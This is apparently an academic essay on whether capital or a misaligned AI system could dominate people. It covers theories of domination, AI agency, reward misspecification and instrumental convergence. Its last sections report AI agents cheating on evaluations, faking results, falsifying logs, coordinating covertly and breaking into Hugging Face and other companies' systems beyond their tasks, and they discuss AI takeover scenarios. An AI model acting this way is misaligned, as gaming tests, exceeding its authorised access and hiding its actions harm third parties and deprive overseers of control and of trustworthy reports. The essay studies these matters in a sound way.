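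A price, unlike a landslide, results from people's decisions about what to buy, sell and plant. So there are people to complain to, though it is less clear that anyone is to blame. *Capital* presents the conduct of capitalists as strongly shaped by competition, and *Impersonal Domination in Marx's Capital* examines how responsible they can then be for the market's effects on workers. But growers can complain without blaming anyone for planting trees, for example by demanding that governments guarantee a minimum price.

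Vrousalis, in *The Capitalist Cage*, also thinks that capitalism involves domination, but denies that structures do the dominating. Suppose a man finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price to pull her out. If she could as easily have found him there, this is only one person dominating another. But if someone pushes women, and only women, into pits, men in general gain a hold over women, and the domination becomes structural. Structural domination involves a dominator, a dominated person and what Vrousalis calls a regulator, which is a person, role or norm that upholds the relation between them. Under capitalism, the capitalist dominates the worker, and the main regulator is the state, which enforces property rights. The regulator is like a cathedral's roof, which enables the walls to support one another but is not itself a wall. On this view, people who say that structures dominate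 mistake what makes domination possible for the dominator.

The dominators need not act together. Vrousalis imagines a prison with 990 prisoners and 10 guards, in which a prisoner occasionally squeezes through a loophole and becomes a guard. The loopholes are small, and guards remain about 1% of the population for as long as the prison lasts, although nobody planned this. Each guard has an interest in keeping order and expects to gain from it. The guards as a group therefore have power over the prisoners, even though they share no intention. If capitalists are in the same position, capital can dominate workers without being an agent itself and without capitalists conspiring, because individual capitalists are agents.

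This leaves the question of whether power that people hold without doing anything is really theirs. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh 2025) describes a strong intuition that agents have power only through their intentional actions. On that view, an employer whose workers accept low pay because jobs are scarce may simply be lucky. But not all of the employer's advantages are luck, since the employer can also dismiss people, and the threat of dismissal is more serious when jobs are scarce.

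Gädeke's structural account of domination starts from a problem with Pettit's definition. Pettit counts a mugger with a gun as dominating the victim. But if the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, the mugger seems to dominate everyone in the park within range, including a sunbather who has noticed nothing. If only the person at gunpoint is dominated, domination is hard to distinguish from interference. Pettit narrows the capacity reading by requiring that the mugger be aware of the potential victims, but this does not fully remove the difficulty.

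Gädeke argues that domination requires norms and practices that systematically empower some people and disempower others. A mugger whom any passer-by or police officer would stop has only an opportunity to rob people, and dominates nobody. In a society that tolerates the robbery of women, the same mugger dominates women in the park but not men. The bystanders and officials who let it happen are "peripheral agents", who sustain the mugger's power without having it themselves. A woman in that society who avoids men altogether is still subject to what Gädeke calls systemic domination, because under its norms she lacks an equal say in how others may treat her. Pettit would say only that she is at risk of domination. Systemic domination is still "not agent-less", because it consists of what countless peripheral agents do.

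Roberts, Vrousalis and Gädeke thus all include agents in their accounts of domination, whether as buyers and sellers, capitalists or people who go along with a norm. They reject the requirement that a single agent, or a group with a common plan, must direct the whole arrangement. Their accounts fit the claim that capital dominates only through human action, and they don't support the idea that domination can occur without people to carry it out.

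### Cordelli's alternative

Cordelli argues that domination is the wrong complaint about capitalism, partly because ownership alone does not give capitalists the power to dominate. Slaveholders have power over slaves simply by owning them, but factory owners have power over workers only while investors expect the factory to make money, and no owner controls what investors expect. When American interest rates soared in the early 1980s, factories across the industrial Midwest closed, although their machines worked as well as before.

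This shows that owners can lose their power, but they still have it until then. Creditors could also ruin a slaveholder and seize his estate, including his slaves, but he dominated those slaves until that happened. Similarly, a factory owner who may be bankrupt next year can still dismiss workers today.

Cordelli has a better argument, that the notion of impersonal domination is incoherent. On this account, domination involves either subjection to somebody's will or harm to a person's status, but the market is a "rule of none" that has no will and subjects everyone equally. The point about wills is a difficulty for Roberts, who has to say what else makes a power dominating. The point about status is less convincing. The crash that ruins the coffee grower may let a trader with savings buy the farm cheaply, and the grower may then have to work for the trader. Mau likewise argues that the market's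 power over everyone presupposes the power of owners over people without property.

For Cordelli, the distinctive wrong of capitalism is alienation. Private investors decide which industries will grow and which will shrink, and so they shape what a society will be like in thirty years. Citizens therefore cannot see their society as something they made together, or affirm it as an expression of their own priorities. This complaint would apply even if every worker had a kind employer and good pay. It would also apply if workers owned their firms, which is why Cordelli wants public control over investment.

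The five accounts can be compared on three cases. None of their proponents discusses this coffee crash, and some entries extend an account to a case it was not written for.

| Account | Benevolent slaveholder | Price crash | Avalanche |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettit | Dominates | No domination, because no agent interferes | No domination |
| Roberts | Dominates | The market dominates the grower | No domination |
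| Vrousalis | Dominates, with the law as regulator | The price does not dominate, but owners may dominate those it ruins | No domination |
| Gädeke | Dominates, because law and custom back the owner | Domination only if norms systematically disempower growers | No domination |
| Cordelli | Dominates | Alienation, not domination | No domination |

The view that domination requires an agent and the view that it requires social relations agree about the slaveholder and the avalanche. The slaveholder is an agent who has power only through social relations, such as laws and the people who catch runaways, while the avalanche is not an agent and does not arise from social relations. The views disagree only about the price crash, which arises from social relations but has no single agent behind it. The remaining possibility is an agent whose power does not depend on social relations at all, and there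 is no clear historical example of one.

### An AI system with unchecked power

Suppose an AI system has goals, acts on them, and controls enough automated factories, power stations and weapons that nobody can stop it. It doesn't need human help. For now it leaves people alone, because nothing they do gets in its way.

On Pettit's definition, this is a plain case of domination. The system can interfere with nearly any choice people make, and no one can hold it to account. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) reaches the same verdict about a superintelligent AI that wishes people well. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked in 1970 that people might be lucky enough to become the computers' pets, and Sparrow replies that "the pets of kind owners are still pets." If this is right, misalignment is not what makes a superintelligent AI dominate people. A system with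 exactly the goals its developers intended could dominate everyone, including the developers, if nobody could overrule it.

In Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, the philosopher Luck disagrees, saying that such a system need not leave people less free if it is the right kind of agent, one that gives people as much freedom as it can while remaining able to interfere for the right reasons. Anyone who accepts Pettit's verdict on the kind slaveholder will ask why an AI system's good character should count when a slaveholder's does not.

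One possible answer is to build a system that *could not* want to harm people, which would resemble the disabling neurosis that Pettit allows for. Sparrow doubts that a system with such fixed desires would be an agent. But most parents could never bring themselves to do certain things to their children, and they are still agents. Sparrow's more serious doubt is whether anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Fixing its desires would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of what is good for people.

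The other accounts give less definite answers:

- **Roberts.** The market dominates because it consists of people's decisions, which an AI system running its own factories would not. If the system dominates, it must do so for another reason, such as that people have to defer to its will as they would to a master's.
- **Vrousalis.** Domination can exist without a regulator. If Adam extorts Eve in a world that contains only the two of them, he dominates her. An AI system that was an agent could presumably do the same to everybody. The domination would become structural if states or companies upheld its authority.
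- **Gädeke.** She sets aside "a deity or an alien" powerful enough to rule without anyone's support, because she regards status and domination as social practices between humans. Her account covers an AI system that rules through obedient officials, but leaves open what to say once it can dismiss them.
- **Cordelli.** An AI system with a will would escape the objection that there is no dominating will. But even a trustworthy and transparent machine that made life's major decisions for someone would alienate that person, who could not see the resulting life as their own.

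The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses "algo-bosses", present-day programs that assign work in warehouses and dismiss workers who fall behind or cut their hours. Workers usually cannot contest these decisions. On Vrousalis's account, the employer would be the dominator, and the program would help uphold the employer's power. Hamilton reports an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that algorithms cannot be dominating agents because they have no wills, so government by algorithm might even reduce domination. They add that this would require citizens to have equal influence over the people in charge. Hamilton thinks that the algorithms behind social media and advertising already dominate users, who cannot hold them or their makers to account. Both positions depend heavily on who controls the people behind the program. If the program had goals and nobody could control it, the answer to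 that question would no longer settle whether there was domination.

People might not notice the change. An AI system could act through prices and supplies, and its power would then be impersonal in that it acted on people's surroundings, and abstract in that it was hard to detect. A coffee grower might be unable to tell whether the price had fallen because of other growers' harvests or because an AI system had lowered it to get the land. The grower would lose the farm either way, even though in the second case there would be an agent to blame.

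### A dilemma about agency

Anyone who thinks that agency makes AI domination new has to decide whether domination needs an agent.

If domination needs an agent, an AI system with goals is a clearer example of a dominator than capital is. But this requirement weakens the argument that AI domination is new. Capital as a whole would not dominate anyone, so there would be no domination by capital for AI domination to differ from. The AI system would also belong to the oldest and most familiar category of dominators, along with slaveholders and tyrants.

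If domination does not need an agent, capital can dominate without being one, and agency does not seem to be what makes an AI system's power dominating either. A program with no goals that came to control the food supply might dominate people as much as one with goals.

The second half of the dilemma is slightly hasty. People can become citizens by birth or by naturalisation, so birth is not necessary for citizenship, but it is still what makes most citizens citizens. Similarly, a power might dominate either because an agent holds it or because it consists of people's dealings with one another. A fully independent AI system would dominate in the first way and capital in the second, so the system's agency would matter.

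Anyone who takes this approach needs to explain why capital and misaligned AI both count as sources of domination. One suggestion is that both make people's choices depend on decisions in which they have no say, whether those of a machine or of a great many strangers. This excludes a badly built dam, which makes no decisions. Saying only that people made both and could have prevented them would not exclude it, because that is equally true of the dam. But the explanation based on decisions stresses what capital and AI have in common, which is awkward for anyone who wants to show that they differ in kind.

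Agency alone therefore can't support the argument for novelty, which has to rest on the AI system's independence from human help.

### Whether a dominator must be answerable to reasons

A critic can reply that having goals is not enough to make something a dominator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dominated people typically have cause to resent the dominator. It makes sense to resent a slaveholder, who could have listened to an objection and acted on it. It makes less sense to resent a bear, although a bear has goals, perceives its surroundings and may be impossible to stop. If an AI system cannot respond to reasons, living under its power might be more like sharing an island with a bear than having a master.

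Sparrow writes that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". This is a condition for power *not* to dominate. A government meets it if it has to justify itself to citizens who can remove it when they are not persuaded. A ruler whom no argument can influence fails it completely. Sparrow's condition therefore does not support the critic. The critic needs the condition that a dominator must be *able* to respond to reasons, whether or not anything forces it to.

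Marxists can accept this condition and still hold that capital dominates, if they locate its power in what people do. A market cannot respond to reasons any more than a bear can, but legislators and mill owners can hear an argument for a shorter working day. On this view capital would dominate and the AI system would not, which is the reverse of Pettit's verdict. The safety thesis would also not be a critique of capitalism under another name, since it would not describe domination at all.

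The condition is harder to apply to AI than to bears, though. Current language models can state and discuss an objection to their own conduct, and a system able to outwit every government could surely follow an argument. The doubt must be whether the argument could motivate it. Yet some human tyrants understood their victims' objections and did not care, and people still call them tyrants. The critic may answer that a callous human still ought to care, and that nothing similar is true of a machine. Assessing that answer requires knowing what kind of goals an AI system can have, and whether what it says about reasons influences what it does.

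## What it means for an AI system to have goals of its own

Premise 2 of the argument for novelty is that a misaligned AI system could hold goals and act on them itself. People who dispute it often mean different things by "a goal" and by "a goal of a system's own". Computer scientists call many programs agents. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, sees a tension between this usage and that of philosophers, because AI researchers often apply the word without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility.

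### When a system counts as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the most permissive account. Taking the "intentional stance" toward something means predicting its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Chess players do this when they expect a computer to go after their queen, because tracing its calculations would take too long. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour people can usefully and extensively predict this way has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

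Even a thermostat can be described as believing the room is too cold and wanting it warmer, so such a description doesn't show that a system has goals of its own. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) therefore asks whether describing a system as an agent explains it better than describing it as a mechanism. For a thermostat, the mechanical description is complete and simpler, and List thinks much the same is true of a chess computer. But we have no workable way to explain what people do except by what they want. The same would be true of an AI system too complex for anyone to explain mechanically.

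This seems to make agency depend on how good the rival explanations are, so that an AI system would stop being an agent if engineers learned to follow every step of its computation. List has two answers. First, the usefulness of describing a system as an agent can be evidence of agency without being what makes it an agent, just as the success of theories of gravity is evidence that gravity exists. Second, a correct description at one level does not rule out a correct description at another. For example, a voter raised a hand in order to vote yes, even if the movement can also be described in terms of firing neurons.

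Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue instead that a system is an agent only relative to a frame of reference. That would be less damaging to premise 2 than it sounds, because motion is also relative to a frame, and moving objects can still injure people.

On functional accounts, agency depends on whether some of a system's internal states represent its surroundings, whether others assign value to possible outcomes, and whether these states together select its actions. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies the essential property as the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that a system can have in varying degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. On this view, a sponge larva has a little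 agency because it can swim toward light and find a place to settle on a reef, although it cannot plan. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room also has a little agency.

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* distinguishes habitual from goal-directed control within functional accounts of agency. A system under habitual control has learned which actions tend to work well in which situations. A system under goal-directed control represents the outcomes themselves, works out which action leads to which outcome, and picks the action with the highest expected value.

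Psychologists can distinguish habit from goal-directed action in animals by changing how much the animal wants a reward. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unpleasant, for instance by making the rat ill after it eats some away from the lever, and returns the rat to the cage. A rat that was pressing because it expected a pellet slows down, since it no longer wants one, while a rat that was pressing from habit carries on, at least for a while. Researchers could run similar tests on AI systems.

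How a system learned may also matter. In supervised learning, training supplies the right output for each input. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a score for what it does, sometimes long afterwards, so it has to learn actions that gain nothing now but make a later gain possible. Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that this sensitivity to instrumental value makes reinforcement learners agents, while systems trained only by supervised learning are not. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin adds that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead may reasonably count as acting for reasons.

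Language models don't fall clearly on either side of Butlin's line. They first learn to predict text, which resembles supervised learning, and developers then usually add reinforcement learning. Whether they represent the world is partly an empirical question. List cites a study by Gurnee and Tegmark that found individual "space neurons" and "time neurons" in language models, which reliably encode where places are and when events happened. This is evidence that the models represent the world, but not that they have goals. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, the philosopher Frank Martela examined two agents powered by language models and concluded that both had goal-directed agency, made genuine choices and controlled their actions.

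### Stricter accounts

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies all this and compares language models to thermometers. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard can be mistaken, because the thought means something to the person who has it. Language models compute a probability for each possible next word or word fragment and draw one, and Keshet argues that the chance involved in the draw is not a choice. A model may generate several lines of reasoning and select the most consistent, but on this view it neither recognises them as reasons nor commits itself to the one it selects.

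Keshet's argument relies heavily on a description of the system's machinery, so List's point about levels applies to it. The fact that neurons fire with a certain probability does not show that voters have no reasons. Keshet rejects functionalist objections on the grounds that a system has intentional states only if they mean something to the system itself. Whether that requires consciousness is also disputed. Dung and List both define agency without consciousness, partly because nobody has a reliable test for it, and including it in the definition would make agency just as hard to detect.

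Premise 2 doesn't depend on settling this. Keshet concludes that language models cannot bear moral responsibility, but a system that bears none could still represent a power station, assign a high value to controlling it, and select actions that lead to that control. The functional account identifies such systems. The strict accounts matter more to the critic who says that a dominator must be able to respond to reasons. If Keshet is right, then on this critic's view a language model that outwitted every government would be dangerous, as a bear is, but would not dominate anyone.

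### Three meanings of "its own"

Even if an AI system has goals, a critic may say that they are not its own. This could mean three things:

- The system has goals that nobody gave it.
- It has goals that its developers did not intend.
- It keeps its goals when people try to correct them.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they operate within rigid limits set by pre-programmed objectives. They seem to require that an agent have something like goals that nobody gave it. Chai and Railton agree that people still set most of an AI system's goals. A passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and the car works out only the route and the manoeuvres. But Chai and Railton think nothing in the idea of agency requires goals to come from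 outside, since animals form and revise their ultimate goals as well as their plans.

Requiring that nobody gave an agent its goals is too strict a test of whether those goals are its own. People did not choose to feel hunger, and a violinist whose parents insisted on lessons may now love the violin as much as anyone does. That love is the violinist's own because of the part it now plays in how the violinist lives. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, is an intermediate case. Its designers gave it the goal of winning but no human games to imitate, so it developed its own judgement about how to win and found moves that no one had taught it.

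Misalignment concerns goals that developers did not intend, so premise 2 requires only that a system have such goals. A system can have them without offering any resistance. If its developers notice an unintended goal and retrain the system, the goal was a bug.

Resistance to correction can also occur without misalignment. Suppose engineers give a system that runs a dam the goal of keeping the reservoir above a certain level, and this is the goal they intend it to have. Ten years later they want to drain the reservoir for repairs, and the system locks the gates shut. The goal is still the one they intended, but they can no longer change it. The safety thesis requires both conditions, because people could correct an unintended goal if the system did not protect it.

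Some critics say that an AI system's goals are really those of capital. Their claim concerns whose purposes the goals serve, but an unintended goal might not serve anyone's purposes.

### How training can produce an unintended goal

Suppose a company wants a robot to clean floors. It trains the robot in a bare hall with 20 patches of dust, under a camera that hangs out of reach. Removing a patch takes three minutes, and a shift lasts an hour.

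1. The company starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. At first these are random, and the robot wanders about.
2. After each shift the robot receives one point for every patch that the camera can no longer see.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the values so that whatever the robot did in high-scoring shifts becomes more likely.
4. After thousands of shifts the robot clears all 20 patches. By then some of the values may work together as a goal, though nobody wrote one in.

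Two different goals would produce this behaviour. The robot might aim to remove dust, or it might aim to get dust out of the camera's sight. Let *c* be the number of patches of dust it removes and *v* the number that disappear from view. The reward is *v*. In a bare hall, *v* = *c* on every shift, whatever the robot does, because removing dust is the only way to make it disappear from view. A robot that aims to raise *c* therefore behaves the same way and earns the same reward as one that aims to raise *v*, so the training algorithm cannot select between them on the basis of reward.

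The company then sells the robot to an office with 40 patches of dust and a large rug. Pushing a patch under the rug takes a minute and a half.

| The robot's goal | Points in the hall | Points in the office | Patches removed in the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove dust | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Get dust out of the camera's sight | 20 | 40 | 0 |

The two goals scored 20 each because the hall had no rug, so training didn't cover a situation where they would score differently. Even a careful inspection of the hall after every shift would have produced the same scores. A better measure starts to matter if training continues in the office, where the camera gives twice as many points for hiding dust as for removing it. Further training there would strengthen the unintended goal. Christiano describes the same kind of problem with ratings, where a false answer that pleases the rater scores as well as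 a true one.

The example doesn't show which goal the robot would acquire. That depends on what is easier for the network to learn, the order in which it meets different situations, and luck. The robot may also have no goal in the demanding sense. It may have acquired only a habit of running its brush over dark patches, in which case it would clean the office as it cleaned the hall and never discover the rug. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns against relying on the word "agent" to settle this. Researchers were already using the word for the products of reinforcement learning by 1995, before deep learning, so it is no evidence that training produces agents. The post does accept, as weak evidence, the fact that reinforcement learning works on tasks such as video games and robotics, which appear to require autonomous action.

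The rug case is similar to that of the spoiled pellets. A robot that represents outcomes could work out that dust under a rug can't be seen, even if it had never hidden any before. If it hid dust there on its first day in the office, habit would be a poor explanation. This ability also makes more capable systems a greater worry, because a better planner finds more ways to reach whatever goal it has, including ways its developers did not think to rule out.

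### Whether most goals favour acquiring power

Hiding dust is very different from taking power from humanity. The usual argument connecting them is the claim in Bales's summary that power helps with almost any goal. This claim is part of a broader thesis called instrumental convergence, associated with Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. Either of the two robots would achieve more if nobody switched it off (self-preservation), if it had a second body (resources), if it understood offices better (self-improvement), and if the company never changed its goal (preservation of its desires).

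*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that the usefulness of power for most goals does not show that agents will pursue it. Even if they do, it does not follow that they will pursue enough to disempower humanity. Most people sometimes pursue money, but far fewer rob banks, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over everyone else. This is partly because they expect to fail, but also because most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power but do not obliterate every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

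These comparisons help only if AI systems share some of the concerns that restrain people and states. A robot whose only goal was to make invisible dust would have no aversion to world domination and would consider it only as a means to that goal. But training might well produce a mixture of goals and restraints, and a system with even a weak aversion to harming people might be satisfied with much less than world domination.

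The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), asks what follows if we know nothing about an agent's desires and so treat them as random. Gallow finds that rational agents would then lean toward preserving their desires and toward choices that leave less to chance or keep more options open. These are only leanings, and Gallow does not count a general drive for power among them.

A small example shows how a leaning of this kind arises. An agent must go through one of two doors. The left door leads to one outcome, and the right door lets the agent choose among three. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it goes right with probability 3/4. With 999 outcomes on the right, the probability rises to 99.9%. A defender of instrumental convergence will say that ruling the world is like going through the door with 999 outcomes, because it opens an enormous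 number of options. This comparison assumes that the agent can get through the door without sacrifice or risk, and that its desires are spread evenly over all possible outcomes. An agent that wants a clean office can probably get one without ruling the world.

The assumption of random desires could also overstate or understate the danger. Developers select for helpful behaviour, which should make real systems safer than ones with random desires. But they also select for success at long and difficult tasks, and gathering resources and avoiding interruption may help systems succeed at them.

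Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a more basic objection to the thesis. The claim that power promotes most goals requires an account of what promoting a goal is. On one family of accounts, an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving it more likely than some alternative would, so the verdict depends on the alternative chosen. Buying a bank gives the robot a better chance of a clean floor than doing nothing, but a worse chance than cleaning. Sharadin examines accounts based on probability and accounts based on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that neither supports the dangerous version of instrumental convergence. The problem seems less serious for a particular system in a particular situation, since one can compare the options it actually has.

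Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals as a means of achieving them, which bears directly on whether an AI system's goals would resist correction. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal does not fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer needs the means to the goal it gave up. If the robot stops caring about dust, it is not irrational for it to ignore dust afterwards.

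This contradicts Gallow's finding of a leaning toward desire preservation, and it seems to give too little attention to the period before the change. Suppose the robot foresees on Monday that engineers will retrain it on Tuesday. On Monday it still has its goal, and locking the door would serve that goal. The timing problem shows that losing a goal need not be irrational, but it doesn't show that a system would let people take the goal away.

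The case for expecting AI systems to seek power is thus weaker than its early statements suggested, though not negligible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes a more modest version, in which a default tendency toward power would be a reason not to be *extremely* confident, before deployment, that a particular system lacks that tendency. Where the possible harm is very large, this doubt is enough to justify precautions. Premise 2 does not depend on the argument about power, since a system could act on an unintended goal without seeking power.

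### The firm as an intermediate case

Dung separates having goals from what he calls efficacy, the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. A chatbot that only produces text has little efficacy, because a person must act on what it writes. A language-model agent has more, because it is a language model connected to tools that let it run programs, send messages or operate machines. Such agents often wait for instructions, but List compares this to hibernation, since an animal that is dormant for part of the year is still an agent when it wakes.

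The table applies the accounts of agency, the three meanings of "its own" and efficacy to five cases. Several entries are matters of judgement.

| Condition | Thermostat | Market | Firm | Language-model agent | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best explained as an agent | No | No | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Represents outcomes and selects actions by them | No | No | Yes, through its members | To some degree | Yes |
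| Meets strict accounts | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Goals nobody gave it | No | No goals | Rarely | Rarely | Some |
| Goals its makers did not intend | No | No goals | Possible | Possible | Possible, if parents count as makers |
| Can resist correction of its goals | No | No goals | Yes | Possible | Yes |
| Acts without other people carrying out its decisions | Yes | No | No | Yes, where it controls the tools | Yes |

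The thermostat acts without human intervention, but that is not enough to make it an agent. The market is not an agent for a different reason. As with the two mills, its participants select their own actions, but nothing selects the overall outcome.

A firm does select. Suppose three directors must decide whether to repair a boiler, and the firm's rule is to do so if the boiler is dangerous and the firm can afford the work.

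| Director | Dangerous? | Affordable? | Repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote only on whether to repair the boiler, the firm leaves it unrepaired despite officially considering it dangerous and affordable to fix. To avoid such contradictions, the firm can have them vote separately on whether the boiler is dangerous and whether the repair is affordable, then apply its rule to the answers. It then repairs the boiler although two of the three directors think it should not, so the decision belongs to the firm in a way that it does not belong to most of the directors.

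List argues that suitably organised groups, such as firms, are agents because they can meet the functional conditions for beliefs and desires, though their hardware is "social as opposed to electronic". One objection is that outside forces control what corporations do. List cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who replies that corporations act from their own reasons-responsive mechanisms. Competition limits what a firm can do, as it limited the mill owner, but a firm can still pursue its own goals within those limits, just as a farmer can within the limits set by the weather.

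A firm can also acquire goals that its founders did not intend. Imagine a hospital founded to treat the poor, whose income depends on how many beds it fills. Filled beds play the same part here as the camera in the robot's training. Managers who fill beds get promoted and hire others like themselves. After thirty years, the hospital turns away poor patients with minor complaints and keeps rich ones longer than necessary. If the founders' heirs object, the hospital's lawyers may defend the policy.

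So a firm can hold unintended goals, select actions that promote them and resist correction. But it does all of this through people, and its acts are also the acts of human beings. Directors vote, a manager signs the order, and a fitter repairs the boiler. When the hospital turns a patient away, somebody at the desk has to do it, and that person could refuse.

Premise 2 says that an AI system could act on its goals "itself", which can mean two things. On the weaker reading, the action promotes the system's own goal and results from its own decision. Firms already act themselves in this sense, so a misaligned AI system would be no more novel than a misaligned firm or hospital. The argument for novelty therefore depends on the stronger reading, that no human being has to carry out the action.

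The two readings can be hard to tell apart within a single organisation. If the hospital replaces its receptionists with a language-model agent, the hospital's goal and rules may stay the same, but there will no longer be a person at the desk who could refuse.

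## Evidence that AI systems act against their developers' intentions

Premise 2 concerns only what a misaligned AI system could do, but there is now a good deal of evidence about what real systems do. Some comes from tests by AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the rest from tests that went wrong, in which AI agents broke into the computers of organisations uninvolved in the tests. Hardly anyone disputes that these things happened, but people disagree about whether the systems had goals and in what sense those goals were their own. Goals could be a system's own in the sense that nobody gave it those goals, that its developers did not intend them, or that it would keep them when people tried to correct it.

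### Cheating on tests

AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some looked up answers online, some got around network restrictions and some just guessed. AISI had misconfigured one task, making it impossible, and a model working on it tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they admitted it and called it wrong less than half the time, but AISI doesn't think they were trying to deceive anyone. Stronger models did not cheat more than weaker ones, so AISI attributes the behaviour more to training than to ability.

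These results resemble the case of the floor-cleaning robot that hides dust under a rug. The developers wanted a model that solves problems within the rules, and they seem to have got one that aims for a pass by any available means. That supports the second meaning of "its own", an unintended goal. It doesn't support the first, because AISI set the tasks, or the third, because nobody tried to correct the models while they worked. Some of the cheating may also have been habit, since a model that has often found answers on the internet might search for them without representing a pass as an outcome.

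Such behaviour also occurs outside AISI's tests. The Decoder reports that in May 2026 the evaluation organisation METR documented 44 incidents in which agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes faking results or hiding what they had done. The count gives little indication of how often this happens, but Anthropic does give a rate for its model Claude Mythos 5.1. Monitoring found violations in fewer than 0.01% of completions, all aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at an independent goal. At that rate, a model that produced ten million completions a day could still commit up to a thousand violations in that time.

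### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began with a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret code. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone and without internet access. By mid-July, agents had got online and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

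During six days at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had made contact through an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

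The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool a grader they believed would check their work. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the practice programs cannot be broken into in the specified way. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the secret code for any task, including the impossible ones. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would inspect their records and reject a code obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have handed in their codes at the start. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that none of their further work raised their scores.

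Habit explains this poorly, because the agents had never encountered the grader, which did not exist, and so could not have learned a habitual response to it. They formed a representation of an obstacle, compared ways around it and kept at this for days. The goal of getting a passing score best explains their conduct, whereas OpenAI wanted to learn whether they could solve the tasks. OpenAI also found that attempts to look for hidden files and probe the testing system's limits had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced these attempts. This is strong evidence for the second meaning.

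The incident also offers some evidence for the first. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and other access for the group, which they called a "swarm" or "collective". Others agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail, so that the rest could learn about the grader. No human gave them these aims, but they got them from one another, and the group's main project was still to beat the test. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were rewarded for legitimate teamwork. The aims were therefore new, but not independent of what people had trained the agents to do.

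The evidence supports the third meaning less than the dramatic story suggests. OpenAI's security team unknowingly wiped an earlier message board when it rebuilt a damaged system, and agents had a new one within days. The new agents seem simply to have rediscovered the possibility, although the episode looks like defiance. Agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified entries. Those entries were small trials, and wherever the agents gave a reason, they wanted to deceive the automated grader, not a person. When Hugging Face shut out the agents still running, some noted that their passwords no longer worked, and then waited.

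OpenAI quotes some agents that called the attack unethical and left. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in, though agents recognised that it was wrong and outside their task. One agent that had objected to harming real systems changed course when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Limits in both the investigation and the test should temper any conclusions. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents powered by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable and that they cannot rule out deception. OpenAI had also run the test without safeguards that its customers' systems have. When it later tested the same kind of task with the ordinary ChatGPT set-up, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

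### When stated reasons do not guide actions

A critic may hold that only something able to respond to reasons can dominate people. Four incidents at Anthropic and one at AISI are evidence about whether AI systems can respond to reasons.

Anthropic disclosed in late July that its Claude models had broken into three companies during security tests. According to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with an outside firm, whose supposedly sealed test environments had internet access. The models were instructed to attack fictional targets but attacked real ones. Anthropic at first thought they had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise, because they repeatedly wrote this in their reasoning. It withdrew this explanation in September, and now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's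 beliefs from Claude's own statements.

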